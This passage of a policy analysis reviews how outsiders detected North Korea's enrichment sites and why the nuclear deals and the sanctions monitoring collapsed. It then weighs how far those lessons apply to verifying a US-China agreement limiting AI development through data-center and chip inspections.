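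The IAEA has not settled the difference. Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026) reports that the IAEA said the building could hold up to 28 cascades, but could not confirm how many centrifuges each contained, how well they performed or how much they ran. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites VERTIC's estimate that North Korea has the capacity to make about 375 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year in total, enough for about 13 bombs by the IAEA's planning figure. The estimate assumes that every plant is running at full capacity and making weapons-grade material, and outsiders cannot check either assumption.

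The most recent discovery took about two weeks. North Korea began another extension to its original enrichment building at Yongbyon in mid-September 2026, and *North Korea expanding uranium enrichment facility at Yongbyon* (Zwirko, 2026) reported the work from commercial images on 29 September. Grossi told the Board on 18 November that the extension's exterior had been complete by late October, according to *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (AFP, 2026). Analysts already knew the building and had good reason to photograph it often, so this was a much easier test than finding a new site.

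### Kusong

On 6 March 2026 South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told parliament that North Korea was enriching uranium at Kusong, about 45 kilometres west of Yongbyon, as well as at the two known sites. He attributed this to Grossi, but Grossi had not mentioned Kusong in the speech Chung cited (Park and Park, 2026, *Seoul denies classified info leak after US protests minister's NK nuclear facility*).

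His ministry said he had drawn on public research, including a 2016 report by Albright's institute. That report described an early development site from the 1990s and early 2000s that might have held up to 300 centrifuges, probably in tunnels beside an aircraft factory. 38 North's *New Fabrication Buildings at Kusong Facility* (2026) found no other public evidence of a centrifuge site at Kusong, now or in the past two decades. Satellite images show two tunnel entrances near the factory, according to Daily NK, but they can't show what is inside. An old development site at Kusong could be the missing research site on Heinonen's list, but that wouldn't mean it is a production plant today.

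South Korean media reported that the United States had protested the disclosure of American intelligence and restricted the satellite information it shared with South Korea. If so, the United States may have its own evidence about Kusong. But the reports relied on unnamed diplomats, and the ministry said it knew of no protest. According to the Taipei Times (2026), President Lee Jae-myung called the claim that his minister had leaked secrets "absurd" because the site was already widely known.

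The dispute also points to a weakness in relying on national technical means. The government that owns the satellites decides who sees the images, and it can stop sharing them, even with an ally. The IAEA receives information from its members and buys commercial images with voluntary contributions.

### How long discovery took

A question mark in the table means the date is uncertain. "Confirmation" includes cases where analysts matched North Korea's own photographs to a building, though this is weaker evidence than a visit.

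| Site | Suspected start | Public identification | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumchang-ri | 1989? | 1998, as a possible reactor or reprocessing site | Visits in 1999 and 2000 found empty tunnels |
| Yongbyon, first enrichment plant | 2009? (North Korea's date) | 2010 | 2010, by American visitors |
| Kangson, main building | 2001 (construction); 2003? (enrichment) | 2018 | 2024, from state photographs |
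| Kangson, annex | 2024 (construction); 2026 (enrichment) | 2024, with its purpose in dispute | 2026, from signs of operation reported by the IAEA |
| Yongbyon, second enrichment plant | 2024 (construction) | 2025 | 2026, from state photographs |
| Yongbyon, latest extension | 2026 (construction) | 2026 | Construction reported by the IAEA in 2026; use unconfirmed |
| Kusong | 1990s? | 2016 as a former development site; 2026 as a current plant | None |

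Public identification took about 17 years at Kangson and six months at the second Yongbyon plant. The difference partly reflects better detection, since commercial satellites now photograph North Korea far more often and analysts know what its enrichment halls look like. But the second plant was also easier to find because it is less than two kilometres from the first, in the country's most closely watched nuclear complex. It would have been harder to find in an ordinary industrial town, and harder still underground. The US government also knew about Kangson long before the site was publicly identified.

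North Korea itself confirmed three of the enrichment sites, either by inviting visitors or by publishing photographs. It had reason to do so, because a nuclear arsenal doesn't deter enemies who doubt that it exists. A state that wanted to appear to comply with an agreement would instead have reason to keep such sites secret. Outsiders might then argue about a building for years, as they did about Kangson.

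### What only a visit could settle

The IAEA says that without access it cannot confirm whether a North Korean facility is running, how it is laid out inside or what it is for. For an enrichment plant, the most important unknown is the level of enrichment. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, depending on how operators connect them and how long they run, and the building looks the same from above either way. In 2010 Hecker's hosts told him that they were making fuel. Inspectors could have tested that claim by swabbing surfaces for the tiny particles that enrichment leaves behind and having a laboratory measure how enriched they were.

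Satellites also help little with material that has already left a plant. They might show how large a hall is and roughly when it opened, but the amount of uranium it has produced depends on breakdowns, spare parts and feed supplies, which satellites can't see. Inspectors who arrived now would face the same problem as in 1992, but with many more years of output to reconstruct from records and samples.

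The number of enrichment plants is in dispute. In 2025 Chung said that North Korea was running four, according to ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6* (2026), which summarises the IAEA's August report, mentions three, one at Kangson and two at Yongbyon. Foreign experts are publicly known to have entered only the first plant at Yongbyon, in November 2010.

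## Who or what caused the collapses?

Former officials and scholars still disagree about why the deals with North Korea failed. Some blame North Korea's intentions, others Washington's conduct. The answer affects what better inspections could have achieved, because inspectors can expose a hidden plant but can't make either government want an agreement.

### Did North Korea ever mean to disarm?

Critics of engagement argue that North Korea signed agreements to collect aid and gain time. In *North Korea Denuclearization Requires Rigorous Verification System*, Klingner (2008) wrote that North Korea had used vague wording to put off compliance. He warned that without a timetable, it could drag out the talks until other countries accepted it as a nuclear power. In *When the Same North Korea Policy Fails Over and Over Again*, Ruggiero (2023) notes that five US presidents, from both parties, failed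 to convince three generations of the Kim family that nuclear weapons made them less secure. North Korea has pointed to the fates of the leaders of Iraq and Libya as a warning to countries without such weapons.

The best evidence for this view is what North Korea did while agreements were in force. It bought enrichment equipment during the 1994 freeze. It also helped Syria build a plutonium reactor, which Israel bombed in September 2007, seven months after North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon. Even Siegfried Hecker, who puts much of the blame on Washington, thinks North Korea had turned away from diplomacy by the autumn of 2008. In Hecker and Serbin's *Hinge Points* (2023), he describes the rocket launch of April 2009 as a trap for the new Obama administration. He argues that North Korea expected the Security Council to condemn the launch and wanted a pretext to expel the inspectors and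 test another bomb.

But North Korea gave up a great deal under the freeze, which is hard to explain if it only wanted time. According to Fischer, the 50-megawatt reactor at Yongbyon was due to be finished in 1995 and could have made 40 to 50 kilograms of plutonium a year. If it had opened on time and run at full output, it would have produced at least 280 kilograms by the end of 2002, enough for 35 bombs by the IAEA's planning figure. That is roughly the size of North Korea's whole arsenal in April 2026, which Rafael Grossi estimated at "a few dozen" warheads, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The reactor might have been finished late, but North Korea never resumed work on it or the larger one, even after the freeze ended.

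North Korea's enrichment purchases fit two intentions. Aoki suggests that it may have wanted insurance in case the Agreed Framework failed, or may have planned all along to trade away its plutonium and keep uranium as a route to the bomb. The purchases are good evidence that North Korea wanted to keep the option of a bomb, but they don't show that it would have refused every offer to give that option up.

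If the critics are right, better inspections would have caught the cheating sooner, but North Korea would not have agreed to them. Klingner wanted short-notice inspections of undeclared sites, including the two that North Korea had closed to the IAEA, and suggested automatically referring suspected violations to the Security Council. He saw a rigorous system partly as a test of whether North Korea meant its promise to disarm. Accepting such terms would have been strong evidence of sincerity, but refusing them would have been weaker evidence of bad faith, because a government that fears attack has reason to keep foreign inspectors away from its military sites whether or not it plans to give up its bombs.

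### Enmity as the cause

Sigal ties North Korea's willingness to accept checks to an easing of American hostility, and his best example is the joint statement of September 2005. The same day, Christopher Hill announced that the United States would end KEDO, the consortium that was supposed to build North Korea's reactors. The statement included a promise to discuss new reactors "at an appropriate time", but Condoleezza Rice implied that this discussion would come only after North Korea had verifiably disarmed. Meanwhile, the Treasury was acting against the bank in Macao, and one US official described the policy as "Squeeze them, but keep the negotiations going."

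North Korea tested seven missiles in July 2006 and a nuclear device that October. Three weeks after the nuclear test, President Bush let Hill offer a compromise on the frozen bank accounts. By February 2007 North Korea had agreed to shut down Yongbyon and readmit inspectors.

That sequence supports Sigal, but a critic could read it as evidence that nuclear tests win concessions, since the American concession followed the explosion. The critic could also cite October 2008, when Washington took North Korea off the terrorism list while the North was restoring its reprocessing plant. Secret work also continued when relations were good, which is awkward for Sigal's account. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, dates the high point of relations to October 2000, when the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, visited Pyongyang. North Korea was pursuing enrichment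 at about that time.

Sigal's rule, "no verification without reconciliation", implies that negotiators should worry less about the design of inspections and more about the political terms around them. The rule is hard to test because any refusal can be attributed to insufficient reconciliation. It seems to explain why North Korea slowed or stopped steps it had already begun, such as unloading fuel rods. It is less convincing about undeclared sites, which North Korea did not open to routine inspection at any point in the relationship.

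### Politics in Washington

Aoki looks at four occasions when the United States did less than it had promised or asked for more than was agreed. In January 1995 North Korea was fully complying with the Agreed Framework, but the Clinton administration lifted only minor sanctions. Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, had just won both houses of Congress, so the administration did the minimum the text required.

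The second case is the decision to stop oil shipments in 2002. Aoki argues that this made sense as a punishment but not as a way to limit North Korea's supply of bomb material, because it put the plutonium freeze at risk. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that the enrichment intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for" to destroy the framework. Officials who wanted to preserve it themselves doubted its prospects, and none managed to defend it.

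The other two cases are from 2008, when Washington first moved verification one phase earlier and then insisted on written terms for sampling. Aoki attributes both decisions partly to officials who favoured diplomacy and needed to show sceptical colleagues that it was working. Sigal gives more weight to pressure from new conservative governments in Japan and South Korea. Both probably mattered, since Bush had to consider allied governments as well as opponents of the deal inside his administration.

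An official who took part told Aoki that the president could not have accepted a protocol without sampling or access to undeclared sites. Hill told her he had thought the United States was "OK" on plutonium, but could not go forward when North Korea offered nothing on enrichment. Rice hinted that soil samples might help, but Aoki could not establish how Rice and Hill meant to learn about enrichment from samples without free access to undeclared sites. The demand on which the talks broke down would therefore have revealed little about enrichment, which worried Washington most.

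Aoki acknowledges that her cases can't show how often domestic politics left a commitment untouched, because she chose ones in which the United States had stepped back from its commitments. They also can't show that North Korea would have disarmed if Washington had kept every promise. William Perry, Clinton's defence secretary, told her he thought North Korea would have reciprocated an effort to build normal relations, but he had helped shape the policy himself.

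She argues that better inspections might have helped supporters defend a deal at home but would not have protected it from opponents who objected to any concessions. She also argues that avoiding a vote in Congress makes an agreement easier to sign but harder to carry out. Some members held up money for the Agreed Framework partly because they resented being bypassed.

### Limits that Washington gave up

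Hecker thinks North Korea pursued diplomacy and nuclear weapons at the same time, each as a hedge against the failure of the other. In his view, Washington repeatedly treated this hedging as proof of bad faith and gave up limits worth having. He finds at least six turning points, and *Missed Opportunities With North Korea* (Squassoni, 2023) describes five of them: the end of the Agreed Framework in 2002, the retreat from the joint statement in 2005, the collapse of the food aid deal in 2012, the rejection of a proposed halt to nuclear tests in 2015, and the Hanoi summit in 2019.

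Hecker thinks Washington failed to compare the risk of keeping a flawed deal with the risk of ending it. In 2002 North Korea was probably years from enriching much uranium, but it had 8,000 used fuel rods and a working reprocessing plant. Ending the freeze because of concerns about enrichment let North Korea extract the plutonium in those rods. Hecker saw the result in January 2004, when his hosts at Yongbyon handed him a sealed jar of newly made plutonium.

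He makes a similar case about 2012, arguing that the satellite launch posed a tiny technical risk compared with the benefits of getting observers back into Yongbyon and stopping the centrifuges there. After Washington abandoned the deal, North Korea doubled the size of its centrifuge hall within about two years. Its stock of bomb material grew from enough for about five weapons when Barack Obama took office to enough for about 25 when he left, according to figures from *Hinge Points* quoted in Sigal and von Hippel's (2023) review.

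But a pause at Yongbyon would not have stopped enrichment elsewhere. Kangson may have been running since 2003, and the 2012 deal did not cover it. Hecker's visits showed that North Korea could undo its disablement steps within a year. Squassoni points out that Hecker's argument assumes the right incentives would have produced cooperation, and Hecker accepts that North Korea sometimes turned back to its weapons too soon.

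North Korea's January 2015 proposal is a better example of a missed opportunity. It offered to suspend nuclear tests if the United States and South Korea suspended joint military exercises, and the United States rejected the offer the next day. North Korea went on to conduct three more nuclear tests. Seismic stations around the world can detect any nuclear explosion large enough to matter here, so verifying the suspension would not have required inspectors or a declaration. If North Korea had broken its promise, the allies could have resumed their exercises within months.

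Responsible Statecraft (2023), the magazine of an American think tank that favours diplomacy, concluded that settling for something at any of these points would have left the United States better off. That is probably true of 2002 and 2015. For 2012 it depends on how much uranium North Korea was already enriching elsewhere, which outsiders still do not know. Under Hecker's approach, inspections at known sites would have been valuable even if they could not show what else existed, provided Washington accepted limits on future activity without first insisting on a complete account of the past.

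### Caught in 1993, unpunished in 1994

The four explanations deal mainly with why the bargains broke down. But North Korea also broke rules it had no right to bargain over, and outsiders caught it several times with little effect.

In January 1992 the Security Council declared that its members would take "appropriate measures" if the IAEA reported a violation. Fourteen months later the IAEA reported one by North Korea. On 11 May 1993 the Council responded with a resolution that urged North Korea to comply but imposed no penalty. The voting record in the UN Security Council's *S/RES/825(1993)* (1993) shows 13 votes in favour, including Russia's, with China and Pakistan abstaining. Fischer, whose history the IAEA published, thought the Council's reluctance to act was perhaps more serious than the IAEA's failure to get its inspection.

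On 16 June 1994, after North Korea had unloaded its reactor, the United States proposed sanctions that would gradually get tougher. North Korea had already said that sanctions would mean war. Perry and his assistant secretary, Ashton Carter, later wrote that they had prepared plans to strike the nuclear facilities and to mobilise hundreds of thousands of American troops for the war that would probably follow (Dawn's *Clinton almost attacked N.Korea*).

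South Korea would have suffered much of the harm from a war. Its defence minister told Perry in April that another war would leave the country "totally wiped out", according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2014). The Washington Examiner's *History lesson* reports that Pentagon planners estimated up to a million military and civilian casualties. Former president Jimmy Carter then announced the outline of a deal on CNN from North Korea, which made it very hard for Clinton to order an attack.

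The threat of force may have helped secure the freeze, though North Korea was also promised reactors and oil. It faced no penalty for its false declaration. In Fischer's reading, the United States decided it could accept not knowing how much plutonium North Korea had already separated, as long as North Korea separated no more. More precise evidence would probably not have changed that choice, because the main obstacle to a tougher response was the danger to Seoul.

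### Sanctions and their enforcers

The UN Security Council imposed sanctions under Resolution 1718 in response to North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006. The resolution also ordered North Korea to abandon its nuclear programme and give the IAEA whatever access to people, documents and facilities the agency considered necessary. These terms were broader on paper than anything American negotiators obtained in 2008, but North Korea ignored them.

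By 2017 the Council had adopted ten sanctions resolutions. In the same period North Korea carried out six nuclear tests and fired more than 120 ballistic missiles, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a group of 11 governments. Sigal and von Hippel say the sanctions did little to curb the weapons programme. The sanctions did not lead to inspections, but they may have slowed the programme, and North Korea's request at Hanoi for relief from five sets of them suggests that they hurt it.

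One reason is that the Council depends on governments to enforce its decisions. In 2017 it banned countries from letting North Koreans earn money on their territory, and ordered them to send existing workers home by 2019. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 workers are still abroad, in at least 17 countries, and that they earned $450 million to $800 million for the North Korean government in 2025. It puts 20,000 to 70,000 of them in China and 15,000 to 30,000 in Russia, where it says the authorities disguise some as students. These estimates are uncertain and rely partly on intelligence from governments that oppose North Korea. But even the lowest figure would mean large-scale violations, mostly in China and Russia, which both have permanent seats on the Council.

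### Russia ends the UN panel

From 2009, a UN panel of eight experts reported on how well countries were applying the sanctions. The panel had Russian and Chinese members. According to 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025), both countries used their position to keep violations by their own companies and citizens out of public UN reports.

Russia ended the panel in March 2024 by vetoing its renewal. Thirteen members voted to keep the panel and China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* summarises the debate. Russia's delegate said that the panel published biased information and that the sanctions, which had no end date, had neither stopped the programme nor encouraged dialogue. Russia wanted the whole sanctions regime to expire after a year unless the Council renewed it. The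 American delegate said Russia cast the veto because the panel had started reporting on Russia's own violations. South Korea's delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed." By then Russia was getting munitions and missiles from North Korea for its war in Ukraine.

The American explanation fits the veto better than Russia's, because abolishing the panel did not ease any sanctions. It only removed the Council's own source of evidence about who was breaking them. Russia did have a point about the missing end date, since sanctions that never ease give the target little reason to make partial concessions.

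The 11-country monitoring team began work later in 2024 as a replacement. Its members include the United States, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France, but not China or Russia. Without those two, it is freer to name Chinese and Russian firms, as it does in its report on workers. But no sceptical insider now tests its findings before publication, a check that 38 North calls a challenge function. The team can't add anyone to the UN's sanctions lists, though members can act on its findings under their own laws. In September 2026 North Korea dismissed it as a "ghost group" backed by the United States, as Hou (2026) reports in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings*.

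The Security Council has almost stopped acting on North Korea. China and Russia have blocked it from responding to recent missile launches, and in August 2026 its sanctions committee still had no chair for the year, according to Security Council Report. That October, the 11 countries and the European Union issued a joint statement supporting sanctions enforcement and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions. North Korea replied that pressure would not affect its position as a nuclear weapons state (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)).

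### Detection, agreement or response?

The table classifies each collapse by what went wrong first or did most of the damage. The classification involves some judgement, particularly for 2002.

| Collapse | What outsiders knew at the time | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
| Refused special inspection, 1993 | The declaration was wrong, though not by how much | Response |
| End of the freeze, 2002 | North Korea was buying enrichment equipment, but its plants had not been located | Detection, then response |
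| Stalled joint statement, 2005–06 | The two sides disagreed openly about reactors and sanctions | Agreement |
| End of the Six-Party talks, 2008–09 | The declaration left out enrichment | Agreement |
| Food aid deal, 2012 | North Korea had announced its satellite launch | Agreement |
| Hanoi summit, 2019 | The United States suspected a second enrichment plant | Agreement |
| End of the UN panel, 2024 | North Korea and Russia were breaking sanctions | Response |

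Four of the seven collapses were mainly failures to agree. In 2005 and 2012 the parties accepted wording that they understood differently, in 2008 they could not settle the inspection rules, and in 2019 they could not agree on what Yongbyon was worth. Better instruments would not have resolved any of these disputes, although an agreed way to protect military secrets might have helped in 2008.

The end of the freeze is the one collapse that better detection might have prevented. In 2002 the United States knew enough to accuse North Korea of enrichment work, but not where the work was or how soon it would matter. Inspectors with access to the suspected sites might have found that production was still years away. Officials who wanted to keep the freeze could then have argued for dealing with enrichment separately while the plutonium stayed under seal. They might still have lost the argument,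 because Bolton and his allies wanted to end the framework and its text gave inspectors no right to search for centrifuges.

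## How far does an AI agreement resemble the North Korean deals?

The North Korean record is a useful warning only if an AI agreement could fail for similar reasons. That depends on what the agreement limits and how a state resists it, and North Korea resisted in more than one way.

### Three kinds of uncooperative state

A state can join an agreement and cheat in secret while still receiving inspectors, join and then openly obstruct them or leave, or refuse to join. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why a member might prefer secret cheating to open obstruction, or the reverse. Secret cheating gives the state more time, because the other side may not notice. Shutting inspectors out alerts the other side at once, but it stops the inspectors from learning anything more.

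North Korea went from secret cheating to open violation three times. In 1992 it gave the IAEA a declaration that was almost certainly false, and by February 1993 it was openly refusing access. During the freeze it stopped making plutonium but secretly bought enrichment equipment, then expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and left the NPT. From 2007 it let inspectors back into Yongbyon while leaving enrichment out of its formal declaration, and in April 2009 it expelled them again. Although North Korea did join agreements, since 2009 other governments have had to deal with it much as they would a state that had refused to join.

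Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, says that four states built nuclear weapons outside the NPT while almost every other country kept to it. The four are North Korea and three states that never joined, India, Israel and Pakistan. An AI agreement could probably also survive the absence of a country with few chips. It would achieve little without both the United States and China, and it would need help from other countries that host large data centers.

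Better detection helps against a state that cheats in secret, but it adds little once a state has openly expelled the inspectors. The outcome then depends mainly on how long the state needs to produce whatever the agreement banned, and on what other governments do in the meantime. Members have no right to inspect a state that never joined, so they have to rely on satellites, export controls and offers that make joining worthwhile.

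### How much can a state afford to show?

Arms races are expensive, so rivals should often gain from agreeing to limits, yet they rarely do so. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side look closely enough. But inspectors may also learn things that would help in a war, such as how to attack the base they are visiting.

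They set this out in a model in which one state might arm and the other monitors it. In each round, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the other side detects it with probability τ. Success is impossible to hide, so the attempt comes to light in that round with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). Leaving out the discounting of future benefits, secret cheating does not pay if:

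[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Here *S* is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance and take away after a violation. *G* is what a cheating state gains from arming successfully, compared with being punished, and *k* is the cost of trying. Together these set a minimum level of monitoring, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. The minimum is higher when a state can arm faster or the weapon is more decisive.

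The security requirement limits how much monitoring can reveal. If monitoring reveals too much, the inspecting state would do better to attack or start arming itself than to keep the agreement. If the minimum monitoring needed exceeds this limit, no level of monitoring works for both sides.

In the model, the two sides can always reach a deal, however tempting it is to cheat, if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying. For AI, this would mean that states could agree to limit even a technology that offered a decisive lead, provided that monitors could check the limits without learning anything else. No known method of monitoring data centers reveals so little, but the result is a good reason to work on one.

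Iraq shows how badly the trade-off can go wrong. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. According to Coe and Vaynman, it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look as if it were hiding weapons programmes and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Refusing inspections is therefore weaker evidence of cheating than it seems, whether by North Korea or by a country with a secretive data center. But fear of espionage can't explain why North Korea also submitted a declaration that conflicted with laboratory results.

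How severe the trade-off is depends on what else is at the site. Inspecting a civilian company's plant in a country with a free press reveals less than inspecting a military plant in a country that conceals most of its affairs. North Korea was close to the worst case. Most American data centers belong to companies, which should help, but they may also process work for the armed forces or intelligence agencies.

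In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that AI could make the trade-off harder to manage. An analyst might be able to work out a laboratory's schedule by combining even a sparse record of chip use with satellite images, power consumption and hiring data, and AI makes such analysis easier. A state that fears this will release less data. Its rival then has more doubts and demands more access, which makes the first state more fearful.

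How much doubt to accept is a political judgement, however good the instruments are. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections.

### Reactors, centrifuge plants and data centers

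*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two variables to explain why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, judging by the technology's physical features, how states develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it. The harder it is to tell them apart, the more monitoring an agreement needs. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. With wider use, an inspection might expose more unrelated secrets.

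A study of 24 military technologies compared how easily each can be told apart from civilian technology and how widely it is used. Long-range missiles of the 1970s were easy to tell from civilian rockets and had few uses, so the superpowers could limit them without inspections. Warships are also easy to identify, but navies are so central to military power that states preferred to count ships from a distance. Nuclear technology is hard to sort into military and civilian, but it has few uses outside power stations and bombs. IAEA inspectors therefore learn little about anything else, which helps explain why so many governments accept them.

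Vaynman and Volpe find a "dead zone" with almost no successful agreements where a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Their main example is anti-satellite weapons. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans struggled to find a way to prove that it was not one. Inspections might have helped, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk".

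Vaynman and Volpe rate nuclear technology as a whole and leave out components such as microprocessors, so the separate ratings below are inferences from their definitions.

| Facility | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | How widely do states use the technology? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | Partly: satellites can show that it is running, but not where its plutonium goes | Narrowly | Inspections are necessary and usually acceptable |
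| Centrifuge plant | Hardly, without measurements inside | Narrowly | Inspections are even more necessary, and still usually acceptable |
| Data center | Hardly: a large one is visible, but its work is not | Very widely | Inspections are necessary but expose many other secrets |

On this reading, a data center has the same drawbacks as a centrifuge plant and is also not isolated from other activities. Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges", because inspectors would have to examine the inner workings of systems that governments and companies use for many other purposes. Daley is less pessimistic about limits on computing power. He places large training clusters between missile silos, which are easy to monitor, and biotechnology, which is harder to monitor. The clusters are conspicuous, even though the same machines can do civilian and military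 work.

The prediction also depends on what an agreement bans. Inspectors have to distinguish military from civilian AI only if the agreement allows one and forbids the other. If it capped the number of chips, or banned every training run above a certain size, they would not need to know what a model was for. Similarly, nobody had to establish the purpose of the Yongbyon reactor under the 1994 freeze, because it was not supposed to run at all. But a broad ban also gives up civilian benefits. North Korea was promised power stations and oil in return for its reactors, and it is hard to think of an equivalent for a large AI industry. A broad ban would not remove the other problem either, since inspectors counting chips might still learn a good deal about the people using them.

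*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies both theories to AI and concludes that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. It makes an exception for artificial superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people. It argues that a race to build superintelligence would be self-defeating, so states might accept limits even if inspections exposed more than they liked. That is plausible if both governments believe the race is self-defeating. As Daley points out, a government that expected to win and keep its lead would have little reason to warn its rival.

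Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting behaviour when limits on a technology are too hard to check. The American account of the Shenzhen meeting describes one such commitment, to keep humans involved in military decisions. Governments might detect a violation from its effects, but only after the harm was done.

### What changes between rivals

North Korea was supposed to disarm while the United States kept its weapons. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would presumably limit both, and each would inspect the other. That would remove one of North Korea's standing complaints, that inspectors ignored its demand to look for American weapons in South Korea. Each side could also respond to a refusal simply by suspending inspections on its own territory. But both would have secrets to protect, and the side that is behind may see equal rules as unfair. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance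 Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites work arguing that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, because it seemed designed to preserve America's lead. China might see a cap on computing power the same way if American export controls stayed in place.

China's strength would make an agreement harder in some ways and easier in others. Offers of food and fuel would not win its cooperation, and it can veto sanctions in the UN Security Council. But as a major nuclear power, it has less reason than North Korea had to fear that inspections would prepare the way for an invasion. It also has its own satellites, so it would not have to trust a rival's photographs. There is some shared interest in the problem too. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other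 researchers, discusses how broad goals for AI could become specific claims that each country could check.

Commercial incentives make restraint harder in AI. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that economic competition would keep driving AI development even if governments ended their military rivalry, and that leading in AI brings prestige, whereas some weapons bring stigma. Yongbyon offered North Korea no comparable benefits. Freezing it meant giving up a possible arsenal and some electricity, but no large industry lobbied to restart the reactor.

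Private ownership of data centers could make an AI agreement easier to verify in some ways and harder in others. The North Korean state controlled the facilities, the records and the staff. In many countries, companies run the data centers, and they have customers, suppliers and employees who might notice a violation and report it. But companies may also resist inspections to protect trade secrets. The chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections under the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, and the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the ban on biological weapons partly to protect proprietary information. A government may also fail to declare a private cluster because it doesn't know about it. An inspector who found the cluster would have to work out whether the state had cheated or had supervised its companies badly.

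An AI agreement would be easier to verify while only a few companies make advanced chips. These companies know how many chips they have sold, so inspectors could test whether a state's declaration is complete by comparing it with sales records. The IAEA lacked this check in 1992 because North Korea mined its own uranium and built its own reactor, so no outside supplier knew how much fuel it had. The advantage would shrink if China made enough advanced chips at home, because the state under inspection would then control the main sales records.

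The most awkward difference is that AI models can be copied. The 8,000 fuel rods at Yongbyon could be in only one place, and a seal could show whether anyone had moved them. The owner of a finished model can keep copies in several countries, and deleting one in front of an inspector doesn't show that the others are gone. An agreement to give up an existing model would therefore be much harder to verify than an agreement to give up plutonium. Daley concludes that monitors must detect a banned training run before it finishes. When North Korea broke the seals in December 2002, other governments had a warning while it still had to reprocess the fuel. There may be no such interval after a training run. Controls on chips would still have some use, because whoever obtains a copy of the model needs chips to run it on a large scale.

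### Wide access in South Africa and Iran

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. It did not reveal the bombs until March 1993, but it then gave inspectors wide access to former weapons sites and records. Baker notes that its cooperation helped the IAEA learn what it would take to verify that a country had no undeclared facilities. South Africa had already decided to give up its weapons and wanted other countries to believe it, so it had relatively little to lose by being open. Neither side in an AI agreement is likely to be in that position, since both would presumably keep developing AI within the limits.

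Iran is a closer parallel, because it accepted extensive inspections while it was still an adversary of the United States and still had an enrichment programme. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran limited that programme and six powers agreed to lift sanctions. The inspections could not protect the deal from a change in American policy, and President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that IAEA reports showed Iran at first kept to the terms, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions intensified.

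Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). American and Israeli attacks resumed on 28 February 2026, and the agency stopped all fieldwork in Iran that month. The IAEA (2026) told its Board that fieldwork restarted in early June with a routine inspection of the Bushehr power station. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that, as of 19 November, Bushehr was the only place inspectors had visited in the previous quarter.

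The agency has lost track of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, a short step from weapons grade. It should normally check such material every month. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026), it also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran told it about in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing started.

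In November 2026 Iran said it could not discuss monitoring while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear facilities, and it asked for assurances that information about them would stay confidential. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused it of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical obstacle to inspections. Iran may well want to hide what happened to the uranium, but its fear of attack is also reasonable, since two countries have just bombed facilities it had declared. Whether or not inspection data helped anyone choose targets, other governments may now worry that declaring a sensitive site makes it easier to attack. This is an extreme form of Coe and Vaynman's security requirement, and it would apply to data centers if states came to see them as military targets.

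### How AI researchers use nuclear history

Baker's study is an early and fairly optimistic attempt to learn from nuclear inspections. It covers nonproliferation treaties, American agreements with the Soviet Union and Russia, and bans on nuclear tests. Baker finds no known major failure of the strongest widely used system in any of these groups, but older IAEA safeguards missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Baker concludes that the problems of monitoring AI chips could become about as manageable as those of nuclear inspections. This would require engineers to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and governments to start with a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later.

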